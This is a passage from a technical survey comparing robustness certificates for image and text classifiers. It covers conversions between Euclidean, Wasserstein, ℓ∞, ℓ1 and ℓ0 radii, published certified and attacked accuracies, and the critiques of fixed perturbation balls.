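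‖x′ − x‖ ≤ √2 · Σ_{i≠j} Π_ij ≤ √2 · Σ Π_ij · d(i, j) = √2 · W1(x, x′).

A certificate with Euclidean radius r therefore covers every image within a W1 distance of r/√2. No factor smaller than √2 works for all images, because moving mass between two adjacent pixels gives a Euclidean distance of exactly √2 times the W1 distance.

The same factor of √2 converts Euclidean Lipschitz constants to W1 constants. If a gradient has length at most L, any two of its entries differ by at most √2 · L, so the W1 constant is at most √2 · L. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the difference between two scores has a Euclidean constant of at most √2, and so a W1 constant of at most 2. Moving up to margin/2 units of brightness by one pixel therefore cannot change the network's answer, and this certificate requires no change to the network's design.

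Published Euclidean radii refer to raw pixel values from 0 to 1, not to images scaled to a total of 1. If an image has total brightness M, a W1 radius of ε allows an attacker to move ε · M units by one pixel. The Euclidean certificate then covers

ε = r / (√2 · M).

Brighter images therefore get smaller W1 radii from the same Euclidean certificate. With r = 1.58, a thin digit with 60 units of brightness gets a W1 radius of 0.019, and a thick one with 150 units gets 0.0074.

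### The reverse conversion

Converting a W1 certificate into a Euclidean one loses far more. Suppose that x and x′ have the same total brightness. Some pixels lose a total of s and others gain a total of s, so s is half the ℓ1 norm of the change. One can turn x into x′ by moving only this amount, and none of it has to travel further than D, the largest ground distance between two pixels. So

W1(x, x′) ≤ D · s = (D/2) · ‖x′ − x‖₁ ≤ (D/2) · √n · ‖x′ − x‖,

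where n is the number of pixels. The last step holds because the ℓ1 norm of n numbers is at most √n times their Euclidean length.

For a 28 × 28 image and the straight-line distance, D is 27√2, or about 38, and the factor is 535. A W1 certificate of radius ρ thus guarantees a Euclidean radius of only ρ/535. Brightening each column on the right of a uniformly grey image in proportion to its distance from the middle, and darkening the columns on the left to match, produces a change whose W1 size is 226 times its Euclidean size. A better proof therefore could not lower the factor below 226.

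The best median W1 radius from *Wasserstein Smoothing* is 0.0132. For an MNIST digit of average brightness (about 102 units), this converts to a Euclidean radius of 0.0025 on the usual pixel scale, which is smaller than the Euclidean change of 0.0039 from changing a single pixel by one brightness level out of 255.

Even this small radius covers only changes that keep the total brightness the same. The score with a sensitivity of 1,000 at every pixel has a W1 constant of zero, so its W1 certificate is unlimited. Yet on a 28 × 28 image, a Euclidean change of 0.00004 that darkens every pixel slightly is enough to erase a margin of 1. To cover any change in total brightness, a W1 certificate needs a separate bound on the gradient's entries.

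### The two certificates compared on MNIST

*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) reports a certified robust accuracy of 63.4% on MNIST at radius 1.58, a common benchmark. This appears to be the highest published figure based on Lipschitz constants. Two earlier Lipschitz methods in the same comparison reached 55.8% and 50.1%. The 2023 paper's small convolutional network labelled 96.3% of the unperturbed images correctly.

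Much of the result comes from a tighter Lipschitz bound. On this network, the usual product of layer norms gave an average Lipschitz constant of 266 for the score differences. The new method, which accounts for how successive layers combine, gave 64. With the usual product, barely 1% of the images had a certificate at 1.58.

With M = 102, the conversion gives a W1 radius of

1.58 / (√2 × 102) = 0.011.

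This is slightly below the 0.0132 from *Wasserstein Smoothing*, although the Euclidean network was not designed to resist moved brightness. The comparison is this report's own calculation from published figures. It uses the average brightness for every digit, whereas an exact version would convert each image's certified radius separately.

The limits on pixel values make the converted radius larger. No pixel can change by more than 1, so an attacker moving a given amount of brightness makes the largest Euclidean change by emptying white pixels into black neighbours, one after another. Moving one unit gives a Euclidean change of √2, or 1.41. Moving another half unit between two other pixels adds 0.25 to the sum of squares for each pixel, which brings the change to √2.5, or 1.58. The certificate therefore covers 1.5 units of moved brightness, or a W1 radius of 0.0147 for the average digit.

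The same calculation for CIFAR-10 uses the typical brightness of 1,450 units across the three colour channels. At Euclidean radii r below 1.41, the pixel limits make no difference and the covered amount is r/√2. The table gives the brightness that an attacker can move by one pixel without changing the answer, for at least half of the test images.

| Certificate | Images certified | Units of brightness covered |
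|---|---|---|
| MNIST, noise on flows, published radius | 50% | 1.3 |
| MNIST, noise on flows, sharper radius from the same votes | 50% | 2.3 |
| MNIST, Lipschitz certificate at Euclidean radius 1.58 | 63.4% | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10, noise on flows, published radius | 50% | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10, noise on flows, sharper radius from the same votes | 50% | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt at Euclidean radius 0.42 | 55.8% | 0.30 |
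| CIFAR-10, Gaussian smoothing by Hedayatnia and colleagues at Euclidean radius 0.75 | 54.6% | 0.53 |

With the sharper radius derived earlier, the specialized method does better on MNIST and matches the best Euclidean result on CIFAR-10. Its networks date from 2019, while the Euclidean results on CIFAR-10 rely on years of improvements in training, as well as generated images and denoisers. The same effort would probably improve the specialized certificates too, so the table reflects how far each line of research has advanced more than which distance is better.

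None of these certificates reaches the radii at which researchers test attacks. On CIFAR-10, a W1 radius of 0.005 lets an attacker move about 7 units of pixel mass by one pixel, and a Euclidean certificate would need a radius of 3.8 to cover this. The W1 radius of 0.1 that Wong and colleagues highlight allows 145 units, which would require a Euclidean radius of 17.

### Spread-out and concentrated movements

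The conversion has to allow for the worst case, in which all the brightness moves between a few pixels. If equal amounts move from 100 pixels, each to a different neighbour, a Euclidean certificate of 1.58 covers 11 units of brightness, or about 11% of an average digit's total, compared with 1.5 units in the worst case.

Mass can also move a long way with only a small Euclidean change. Moving 1.5 units by ten pixels gives ten times the W1 distance of moving them by one, but the Euclidean change is no larger. So the Euclidean ball contains many images far outside the W1 ball that the conversion certifies.

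How much the conversion underestimates the true W1 radius depends on the classifier. For the two linear scores on a row of 28 pixels, the shared Euclidean radius of 0.19 converts to a W1 radius of 0.13. The true W1 radius is nearly 4 times as large for the alternating weights (0.5) and about 60 times as large for the ramp (8.1).

Strong attacks are much closer to the worst case for the conversion than the first experiments suggested. In those experiments, Wong and colleagues found perturbations that followed the shapes in the image, which suggested that attacks move brightness in a spread-out way. Wu and colleagues traced this pattern to the approximation in the original attack, which encourages each pixel to spread its brightness evenly over its neighbours. In flat regions these flows cancel, leaving an outline of the edges. When Wu and colleagues computed the attack accurately, the perturbations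 became very sparse, changing only a few pixels.

### What the first attacks measured

A network may withstand more than anyone can prove, so attacks are needed to measure how far robustness carries over. Wong and colleagues compared three CIFAR-10 networks at a W1 radius of 0.1:

| Network | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under the original attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.7% | 3% |
| Certified in ℓ∞ at 2/255 | 66% | 61% |
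| Adversarially trained on Wasserstein attacks | 80.7% | 76% |

The network certified in ℓ∞ kept 92% of its correct answers under Wasserstein attack without having been trained on such attacks, compared with 94% for the network that had.

The ℓ∞ certificate cannot explain this. It allows each pixel to change by 0.0078, so it covers the movement of 0.0078 units of brightness, while the attack could move 145 units by one pixel, more than 18,000 times as much. Training for the certificate may have helped indirectly. It keeps the sum of the gradient's absolute entries small, and two entries cannot differ by more than that sum, so it also limits what an attacker gains by moving brightness. But the certified network was smaller than the standard one and got a third of the unperturbed images wrong. The images it got right may have been easy ones.

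On MNIST, Wong and colleagues saw a similar pattern. The attack fooled a standard network on half of the images at radius 0.5 and on 94% at radius 1.0. Rounding every pixel to black or white before classification hardly helped. The attack needed a much larger W1 radius to fool a network certified in ℓ∞ at 0.1 as often, though that network's accuracy also eventually reached zero.

### Stronger attacks on the trained networks

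These measurements all depend on the original attack, which later work showed to be weak. Hu, Salman and colleagues strengthened it by letting each step change the image more and by stepping in the direction of the gradient itself, whereas the original attack used only the sign of each entry. They then attacked the networks that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist Wasserstein perturbations.

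Hu, Salman and colleagues multiply each radius in their tables by the number of pixels, so the MNIST figures have to be divided by 784 to recover the W1 radius. The CIFAR-10 column is harder to convert because they do not state whether they count 1,024 locations or 3,072 colour values, and their definition adds up the distances of three separately scaled colour channels.

| Radius × pixel count | W1 radius on MNIST | MNIST accuracy, original → new attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy, original → new attack |
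|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.013 | 100% → 90% | 82% → 68% |
| 50 | 0.064 | 100% → 68% | 82% → 35% |
| 100 | 0.128 | 94% → 39% | 82% → 20% |
| 200 | 0.255 | 91% → 8% | 81% → 9% |
| 500 | 0.638 | 83% → 1% | 80% → 1% |

The percentages probably count only images that the trained network had classified correctly, because the 100% figures exceed its accuracy of about 97% on unperturbed MNIST images. Under any interpretation of the CIFAR-10 units, the 76% that Wong and colleagues measured at radius 0.1 falls to 20% or less.

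Most of the improvement at moderate radii came from the direction of the steps. At a radius of 0.128 on MNIST, larger steps alone lowered accuracy from 94% to 88%, and following the gradient lowered it to 39%.

Wu and colleagues measured the radius as a share of the image's total brightness, as the original work did. Their attack searches over transport plans instead of images. The table gives the lowest accuracy they found with attacks that keep pixel values within their allowed limits.

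| Network | MNIST, radius 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | MNIST, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.001 | CIFAR-10, 0.003 | CIFAR-10, 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.4% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 30.3% | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| Trained on the original attack | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 72.4% | 55.5% | 41.2% |
| Trained on the new attack | 92.5% | 80.2% | 59.7% | 76.8% | 67.0% | 56.8% |

On MNIST, a network trained on the weak attack was more fragile at radius 0.1 than one with no special training. Wu and colleagues think the network overfitted to that attack. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of training did give limited protection. A standard ImageNet network did no better than the standard CIFAR-10 one. Its accuracy on 100 photographs fell from 72% to 9% at radius 0.001.

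The new figures may also be too high. In principle, accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows, because a larger ball contains every image in a smaller one. On a CIFAR-10 network that Hu, Salman and colleagues trained with their own attack, accuracy stayed at 43% while the radius grew eightfold, which suggests that the attack got stuck. One of Wu and colleagues' two attacks appeared to weaken on MNIST as the radius grew, apparently because of the step that brings pixels back into range.

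Neither team attacked the ℓ∞-certified networks again, so the evidence that robustness carries over from ℓ∞ still rests on the original attack. There is even less evidence that Euclidean robustness carries over. Hu, Salman and colleagues show one ImageNet photograph that a network trained to resist Euclidean attacks misclassifies after a Wasserstein attack. This proves that such networks are not immune, but we can't estimate their accuracy at any radius from one image.

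### Shifts, rotations and blur

Hu, Salman and colleagues applied natural distortions to a standard network and to one trained on their stronger Wasserstein attack, with the results shown in the table. The distortions were fixed, not the worst ones within a range.

| Distortion | Average size on MNIST, Euclidean / W1 | MNIST accuracy, standard → trained | CIFAR-10 accuracy, standard → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
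| None | 0 / 0 | 98.9% → 92.8% | 94.8% → 84.4% |
| Shift by 5% of the width | 5.2 / 1.0 | 97.8% → 91.2% | 94.5% → 84.0% |
| Shift by 20% | 10.3 / 4.2 | 48.3% → 49.3% | 93.6% → 81.7% |
| Rotation by 5° | 3.7 / 0.5 | 98.5% → 91.0% | 91.6% → 82.8% |
| Rotation by 20° | 7.8 / 1.5 | 91.9% → 79.1% | 64.1% → 70.6% |
| Blur over 3 pixels | 3.2 / 0.3 | 98.6% → 88.0% | 35.1% → 69.5% |
| Blur over 7 pixels | 6.5 / 1.6 | 62.4% → 58.4% | 15.4% → 24.7% |

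The only sizeable gains were on CIFAR-10, for blur and for the 20° rotation, where the gain was 6.5 points. In the other tests, the trained network usually did worse, mainly because it started with lower accuracy on undistorted images.

Lower starting accuracy does not fully explain the trained network's weaker results on MNIST. A 20° rotation lowered its accuracy by 13.7 points, compared with 7.0 for the standard network, and the mildest blur lowered it by 4.8 points, compared with 0.3. Training against moved brightness made this network more sensitive to rotation and blur, which are natural ways of moving brightness.

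On MNIST, a certified Euclidean radius of 1.58 is 49% of the Euclidean size of the mildest blur in the table and 30% of that of the smallest shift. The best published median certified W1 radius, 0.0132, is 4% and 1% of their W1 sizes. Natural distortions are smaller in W1 than in Euclidean distance only in relative terms, and the W1 radii that anyone can certify are smaller still, so at today's radii the Euclidean certificate comes closer to covering these distortions.

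A W1 ball large enough to contain a one-pixel shift of a digit also contains every image an attacker can make by moving all the digit's brightness to neighbouring pixels of their choice. A certificate for that ball must cover those images too, even if only shifts are of interest.

The same comparison is not possible for CIFAR-10. Hu, Salman and colleagues list Euclidean distances of up to 82.6, above the maximum of about 55 for pixel values between 0 and 1, so they must have measured them on rescaled pixels.

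### An experiment to compare the distances

The easiest useful test would be to run the exact Wasserstein attacks on networks that already have Euclidean certificates. On MNIST, the certificate at 1.58 guarantees protection up to a W1 radius of about 0.015 for a digit of average brightness. The test would measure how quickly accuracy falls between that radius and 0.1, where a standard network keeps 63.4% accuracy. If the Euclidean network came close to the 92.5% of the network trained on exact Wasserstein attacks, Euclidean training would already provide most of the benefit.

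A fuller comparison would train one network for Euclidean certificates and another for W1 certificates, with the same architecture and training data. The W1 network could use a first layer that is Lipschitz from W1 to Euclidean distance, or modern training with noise on the flows. Both networks should have the same accuracy on unperturbed images, because a network can gain robustness by giving up accuracy. The researchers would then measure three things for each network:

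- The certified robust accuracy in both distances, using whichever certificate is larger after conversion.
- The accuracy under the strongest attacks in both distances, with fixed total brightness and valid pixel values for the Wasserstein attacks.
- The accuracy under shifts, rotations and blur that neither network saw in training.

Choosing the radii requires a standard independent of both distances, since 1.58 and 0.015 can't be compared directly. One could show people changes of increasing size and record when they first notice a difference or give the image another label. The better distance for natural images would be the one whose ball, at a radius a network can certify, contains more of the changes that don't change people's answers.

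If the W1 network outperformed the other only under Wasserstein attacks, that would justify using it where an attacker can move brightness around. Justifying W1 as a general model of natural changes would also require the W1 network to do better on distortions that neither network was trained on.

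## What a Euclidean certificate says about other perturbations

What a Euclidean certificate of radius r guarantees about another kind of perturbation depends on how large that perturbation can be in Euclidean distance. For moved pixel mass, this gave a W1 radius of r/√2 on images with total brightness 1. The table gives the results for five other perturbations and the Lipschitz bound that a certificate designed for each would need. The input has n values between 0 and 1, and f is a score difference.

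| Perturbation | Lipschitz bound needed | What a Euclidean radius r covers |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞: every value may change by ε | Sum of the absolute entries of f's gradient | ε up to r/√n |
| ℓ1: the absolute changes add up to ε | Largest absolute entry of the gradient | ε up to r |
| ℓ0: any k values may change to anything | Largest change in f when one value changes | k below r² |
| Translation by t pixels (t at most 1) | Largest change in f per pixel of shift | t up to r/s, where s is the Euclidean size of a one-pixel shift of that image |
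| k inserted, deleted or replaced characters | Largest change in f per edit | No fixed number of edits |

The first two rows follow from standard inequalities. If each of n values changes by at most ε, the squared changes add up to at most nε². The Euclidean length of a list of numbers never exceeds the sum of their absolute values. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the same inequalities to extend a theory of Euclidean perturbations to ℓ∞ and ℓ1. The theory does not extend to ℓ0, because a change to a single value can be large in Euclidean length.

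Neither conversion can be improved for all classifiers, because changing every value by r/√n, or one value by r, is a Euclidean change of exactly r. For a particular classifier, the true radius may be larger than the converted one. The linear classifier with gradient (2, −1, 2) has a Euclidean radius of 0.20, which converts to 0.115 in ℓ∞ and 0.20 in ℓ1, but its true radii are 0.12 in ℓ∞ and 0.30 in ℓ1.

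A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the ℓ∞ conversion divides the radius by 55. The standard radius of 36/255 becomes an ℓ∞ radius of 0.65/255, which is less than one brightness level. Stored images use whole levels, so the only stored image in that ℓ∞ ball is the original. The Euclidean ball contains others, because it allows about 1,300 of the 3,072 values to change by one level each. For an ImageNet photograph at the usual resolution, the divisor is 388, and the radius of 1.0 that Hu and colleagues certify with LipNeXt becomes 0.66/255.

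A Euclidean certificate guarantees just as little about ℓ0 perturbations. A colour value that starts at 0 or 1 can change by 1, so a radius below 1 does not cover an arbitrary change to even one such value. Changing all three colour values of one pixel can move the image a Euclidean distance of √3, about 1.73.

The ℓ∞ conversion loses much less when the input has fewer features. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) gives Euclidean certificates for a detector whose attacker may change each feature by up to 0.05. Covering all such changes requires a Euclidean radius of 0.05 times the square root of the number of features, or 0.25 for 25 features. On one dataset, two models each had 65% certified robust accuracy at the converted radius.

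### Why ordinary layers fail in ℓ∞

Networks designed for ℓ∞ avoid the conversion, but the usual way to build a Lipschitz network works badly in that norm. A linear layer is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ if the absolute weights in each row add up to at most 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that networks that stack such layers with any 1-Lipschitz elementwise activation cannot represent some very simple robust classifiers.

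A classifier must detect whether any pixel is white in an image of d pixels, each black (0) or white (1). The data are the all-black image and the d images with exactly one white pixel. Any two of these images are 1 apart in ℓ∞, so a radius of 1/2 is possible. The score "largest pixel value minus 1/2" achieves it, because changing each pixel by at most ε changes the largest value by at most ε. Zhang and colleagues prove that an ordinary Lipschitz network cannot certify an ℓ∞ radius above 1/(2d) on such data, which is about 0.0006 for 784 pixels.

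For this task there is a short proof:

1. Turn one pixel white and record how much each unit changes from its value on the all-black image. Average this change over the d choices of pixel. For an input unit the average is 1/d, since each pixel changes in only one of the d images.
2. A unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum whose absolute weights add up to at most 1, so its average change is also at most 1/d. The activation cannot increase it.
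3. By repeating this step, each of the two class scores changes by at most 1/d on average, and their difference by at most 2/d.
4. To have a margin of m on every image, the difference must go from −m to at least m, so m is at most 1/d. The certified radius in ℓ∞ is half the margin.

Taking the maximum preserves the full signal from a single pixel, which a weighted sum dilutes. Zhang and colleagues extend the limit to every non-constant rule that depends only on the number of white pixels, such as a majority vote.

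Sorting solves this problem because the k-th largest of a list of numbers is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ for every k. MaxMin, the activation common in Euclidean networks, sorts only pairs, so finding the maximum of many values takes many layers. For 3,072 inputs, Zhang and colleagues' result requires more than twelve layers, while earlier MaxMin networks for ℓ∞ had at most four. The ℓ∞-distance network replaces each unit's weighted sum with the ℓ∞ distance between its input and a trained vector, plus an offset. If every entry of the vector is a large negative number −c and the offset is also −c, the unit returns the largest input. Two layers of these units can represent any rule on black-and-white pixels.

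Zhang and colleagues' own design, SortNet, generalizes both. A unit shifts its inputs by trained offsets, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest, and computes a weighted sum with weights

1 − ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ², …

Sorting thousands of values for every unit would be slow, so during training the network keeps each value with probability 1 − ρ and takes the maximum of those it kept. The largest value is kept with probability 1 − ρ, and the second largest becomes the maximum with probability ρ(1 − ρ), so on average the result equals the weighted sum.

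SortNet had a certified robust accuracy of 93.4% on MNIST at ℓ∞ radius 0.3. On CIFAR-10 it reached 56.9% at 2/255 and 40.4% at 8/255. Euclidean certificates have since caught up at the smaller CIFAR-10 radius, even after conversion to ℓ∞. LipNeXt's 55.8% at Euclidean radius 0.42 also holds at ℓ∞ radius 1.95/255, and the 62.8% that Hedayatnia and colleagues certified by smoothing at Euclidean radius 0.5 holds at 2.3/255. The newer networks benefited from generated images or a denoiser, so these results do not show that it is better to certify in the Euclidean norm. To cover ℓ∞ radius 8/255, a Euclidean certificate would need a radius of 1.74, four times LipNeXt's largest on CIFAR-10.

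### Noise in many dimensions

Three papers from 2020 largely rule out avoiding the factor of √n in smoothing by choosing noise suited to ℓ∞.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) starts from a base classifier that uses only the sum of the d input values. Independent noise of standard deviation σ on each value changes the sum by about σ√d, because positive and negative errors partly cancel. An attacker who adds ε to every value changes the sum by εd, which is clearly larger than the change from noise once ε exceeds a few times σ/√d. A smoothing certificate has to hold for every base classifier, including this one, so its ℓ∞ radius can't exceed a few times σ/√d.

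If the winning class has a vote share p and the runner-up has the rest, their bound on the ℓ∞ radius is

σ / √(2d(1 − p)).

For CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the bound allows a certified radius of at most 16/255. Gaussian noise certifies 5.4/255 after conversion from the Euclidean radius, so at that vote share no other independent noise of the same strength could certify a radius more than three times as large. Kumar and colleagues prove a tighter bound for a family of distributions that includes Laplace and Gaussian noise. When the vote is lopsided, this tighter bound is within a constant factor of the Gaussian certificate.

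Matching the noise to the shape of the ℓ∞ ball, which is a cube, makes the certified radius even smaller. Suppose the noise is uniform in a cube that extends a distance b from its center in each coordinate direction. If every coordinate shifts by ε, the original and shifted cubes share only a fraction (1 − ε/(2b))^d of their volume. The resulting ℓ∞ radius is below 2b/d, which is 0.14/255 on CIFAR-10 with the same σ of 0.5.

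*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) considers any noise distribution, including noise that is correlated between pixels. It proves that certifying a fixed ℓ∞ radius at a fixed vote gap requires noise whose variance grows in proportion to d on at least 99% of the values. With Gaussian noise and a vote share of 0.99, certifying a radius of 8/255 requires σ = 0.75 on CIFAR-10 and σ = 5.2 on ImageNet, which is about five times the full range from black to white. The paper concludes that dividing a Gaussian certificate's radius by √d is almost the best that smoothing can do in ℓ∞.

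The most general result comes from Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*. It allows the noise to depend on the image and assumes only that some base classifier can still tell distant images apart after smoothing. Even then, the ℓ∞ radius must shrink like 1/√d. In October 2026, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* still described the converted Gaussian certificate as the way to reach state-of-the-art ℓ∞ results with smoothing.

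These proofs assume that the certificate uses only the vote shares. Yang and colleagues mention an algorithm that also collects other statistics about the base classifier, but it is about 100 times slower. Another option is to restrict the base classifier. Averaging blocks of pixels never increases an ℓ∞ change, so one can shrink an ImageNet photograph to 32 × 32 pixels before adding the noise. This reduces the divisor from 388 to 55, but the image loses detail.

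### Concentrated changes

The shape of the noise also matters in ℓ1, where uniform noise on a cube is a good choice. An ℓ1 attacker does best by changing a single value. If the noise on that value is uniform between −λ and λ, shifting the value by a moves a fraction a/(2λ) of the noisy copies outside their old range. The winning class's vote share p can fall by at most that fraction, so the prediction holds up to an ℓ1 radius of 2λ(p − 1/2). This radius is 38% larger than the one from Gaussian noise of the same variance when p is just above 1/2, but smaller when p is close to 1.

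In 2020, Yang and colleagues used uniform noise to certify 55% of ImageNet images at ℓ1 radius 1.0 and 48% at radius 2.0. The Euclidean certificates of Hedayatnia and colleagues also hold for ℓ1 perturbations of the same radius, and they cover 64% and 40% of images at these radii. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ1 radius 1.0, uniform noise certified 63% of images, compared with 46.6% for converted Euclidean certificates. The specialized ℓ1 certificates are still better in two of these three cases.

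An ℓ0 attacker can change only a few values but can change them completely. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) adapts interval methods to this case. This is difficult because the ℓ0 ball is not convex. Blending two images that each have a different pixel changed gives an image with two changed pixels. Enclosing the ball in a box fails for the same reason as with moved pixel mass, and here the box contains every possible image.

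The smallest convex set containing the ℓ0 ball is the part of the box that also lies inside a stretched ℓ1 ball. For a linear function, the worst case over this set is easy to compute. Suppose changing each of three pixels can lower a score difference by at most 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and the attacker may change two. The exact worst case is the sum of the two largest effects, 0.7. Using the box alone gives a bound of 0.8, and using the stretched ℓ1 ball alone gives twice the largest effect, 1.0, so only the exact calculation certifies a margin of 0.75.

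In high dimensions, the ℓ1-like set has almost the same volume as the exact set but gives a much looser bound. This is because a linear function reaches its extreme values at corners, and the ℓ1-like set has a few sharp corners that contain little volume. Using the exact bound made the leading complete ℓ0 verifier 1.2 to 7.1 times faster on its hardest benchmarks, which use MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

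### Several norms at once

An attacker need not keep to one norm. Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, therefore count an image as certified only if the proof covers an ℓ∞ ball, a Euclidean ball and an ℓ1 ball together. They chose radii for which none of the balls contains another. On CIFAR-10, with radii of 8/255, 0.5 and 1.0, they found:

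| Training | Accuracy without perturbation | ℓ∞ | Euclidean | ℓ1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| Euclidean only | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| Both, from scratch | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 26.3% |
| ℓ∞ first, then fine-tuned on both | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 29.3% |

The zero in the second row is consistent with the conversion, since a Euclidean radius of 0.5 guarantees only 2.3/255 in ℓ∞. The zero means that a certificate is missing, not that attacks succeed at 8/255. In ℓ1 the conversion is too pessimistic, since it gives 56.5% at radius 0.5, while the network has 75.8% at radius 1.0.

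A network trained on both norms may still certify different images in each. Jiang and colleagues add a term to the loss that makes the certified score gaps for the two perturbations similar on images the network already certifies. In their tests, this raised the share of images certified in all three norms by 6.8 percentage points. This robustness comes with lower accuracy, and the best network in the last column misclassifies 60% of unperturbed images.

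A single Euclidean certificate with radius 1.74 would also cover all three balls. On CIFAR-10, Gaussian smoothing reaches such radii only with noise that greatly reduces accuracy on unperturbed images. Jiang and colleagues also consider smaller radii (2/255, 0.25 and 0.5), for which a Euclidean radius of 0.5 is enough. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 62.8% of images at that radius.

Attacks show a similar gap in networks without certificates. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the RobustBench leaderboard and found that robustness in the worst norm was on average 23.5 points lower than in ℓ∞. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) ranked 30 defences, and a defence trained against ℓ∞ attacks came first in ℓ∞ but in the bottom half in the other norms. However, three ImageNet defences ranked near the top in all four norms tested, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

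### Turning a dial instead of changing pixels

Shifts, rotations and colour changes have only a few parameters, but they can move an image a long way in Euclidean distance. Shifting the white vertical line by one pixel moved the image by 7.5. If smaller shifts are drawn by blending the two positions, a Euclidean radius of 1.58 covers shifts of up to 0.21 pixels. Brightening an ImageNet photograph by 0.4 moves it by 155.

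A certificate can instead use a Lipschitz bound in the parameter. Suppose the parameter is brightness, and a smoothed classifier takes a vote over copies of the image, adding one random Gaussian amount with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy. Brightening the image by b and then by a random amount is the same as brightening it once by the sum, so this is Gaussian smoothing in one dimension, and the probit of the vote share is (1/σ)-Lipschitz in b. With σ = 0.3 and a vote share of 0.95, the prediction holds for every brightness change up to 0.49, regardless of the number of pixels.

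Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2024), in *General Lipschitz*, extend this to any "resolvable" family, in which applying two transformations in a row equals applying a single one from the same family. They bound how fast the vote share can fall as the parameters change, then add up the bound along a path from the original image to the transformed one. Where no formula exists, they estimate the bound by sampling noisy copies and constructing the worst possible base classifier for them. With 500 ImageNet images they report:

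| Transformation | Range | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | −0.4 to 0.4 | 69% |
| Contrast | 0.6 to 1.4 times | 68% |
| Translation | up to 56 pixels each way | 49% |
| Brightness and contrast | as above | 62% |
| Brightness and translation | −0.2 to 0.2; up to 56 pixels | 46% |
| Brightness, contrast and translation | −0.2 to 0.2; 0.8 to 1.2 times; up to 15 pixels | 6% |

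For brightness and translation together, the best earlier method in the comparison certified 2%. The sharp drop in the last row occurs because the noise applies three kinds of random change at once. This often pushes the correct class below half of the votes, and the method then certifies nothing. For combined transformations, the guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the numerical estimate.

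Rotation does not fit this framework because rotating a grid of pixels requires interpolation, so two rotations by 5° differ slightly from one by 10°. Jiang and colleagues used a deterministic verifier for rotations. On CIFAR-10, it certified 36.6% of images for all rotations up to 10° either way on their Euclidean-trained network, more than on any of the networks they trained on several norms. For rotations of up to 2° combined with a slight shear, it certified no images on the Euclidean-trained network and 41.4% on one of the others. Euclidean training therefore doesn't reliably help with geometric changes, although the zero may partly reflect loose bounds in the verifier.

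A certificate in transformation parameters covers only the images that the transformation can produce within the certified parameter range. If someone shifts a photograph by ten pixels and then changes one pixel by one intensity level, the certificate does not cover the result.

### Counting edits in a text

Euclidean distance is a poor measure of changes to text. A common encoding represents each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 whose position identifies the character. Replacing one character is then a Euclidean change of √2, while inserting one at the start of a 100-character text shifts every later character by one place, which can be a change of about 14. Both changes have an edit distance (Levenshtein distance) of 1.

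*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora et al., 2025) builds convolutional text classifiers with a known Lipschitz constant in the Levenshtein distance. This distance compares sequences of characters, but the layers inside a network pass on sequences of vectors, so the paper uses the ERP distance between those. Replacing a vector adds the size of the difference between the old and new vectors, inserting or deleting a vector adds that vector's size, and the ERP distance is the smallest total that turns one sequence into the other. If the vectors are encoded characters and their size is measured by the largest entry, every edit adds 1 and the ERP distance equals the Levenshtein distance.

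The certificate then follows the same steps as in the Euclidean case:

1. Bound how far one edit can move the sequence of vectors that represents the text. The bound can be smaller for a particular sentence than for all texts.
2. Bound the Lipschitz constant of each convolutional layer in the ERP distance. An inserted character changes only the outputs whose filter windows touch it, and the ERP distance aligns the rest at no cost.
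3. Combine the bounds into a constant for each score difference, and divide the margin by it.

*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes a method that divides each layer's output by that layer's Lipschitz constant during training, which makes the classifier 1-Lipschitz. One run of the network then certifies a text. Because edits come in whole numbers, a certified radius of 0.9 covers no edits and a radius of 2.5 covers two.

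On AG-News, a collection of news articles in four topics, the method reached a certified robust accuracy of 38.8% for one edit and 13.9% for two. These accuracies are low, given that a couple of typing errors almost never change an article's topic. The method's advantage is speed, as it runs about four orders of magnitude faster than earlier verifiers.

### The case against fixed balls

All of these certificates cover a set of changes fixed in advance, and critics object that such a set never matches the changes that preserve an image's meaning. A ball can be so large that it includes changes that alter the meaning. Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2020 that one can alter a digit enough for people to label it differently while staying inside a ball where a network has a certificate. The certificate guarantees that the network's label does not change, so the label is now wrong. Training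 the network for a larger radius makes this error more likely.

Turning ten pixels from black to mid-grey changes an image by 1.58 in Euclidean distance, which is the radius of the common MNIST benchmark. Ten grey pixels may be enough to close the top of a 4, and some people would then read it as a 9. Every image is within ℓ∞ distance 0.5 of a uniformly grey one, so a classifier that is robust on all images at a radius above 0.5 must give every image the same answer. Using a single radius for the whole test set is also a compromise, because a sloppy 4 is closer to a 9 than a neat 4 is.

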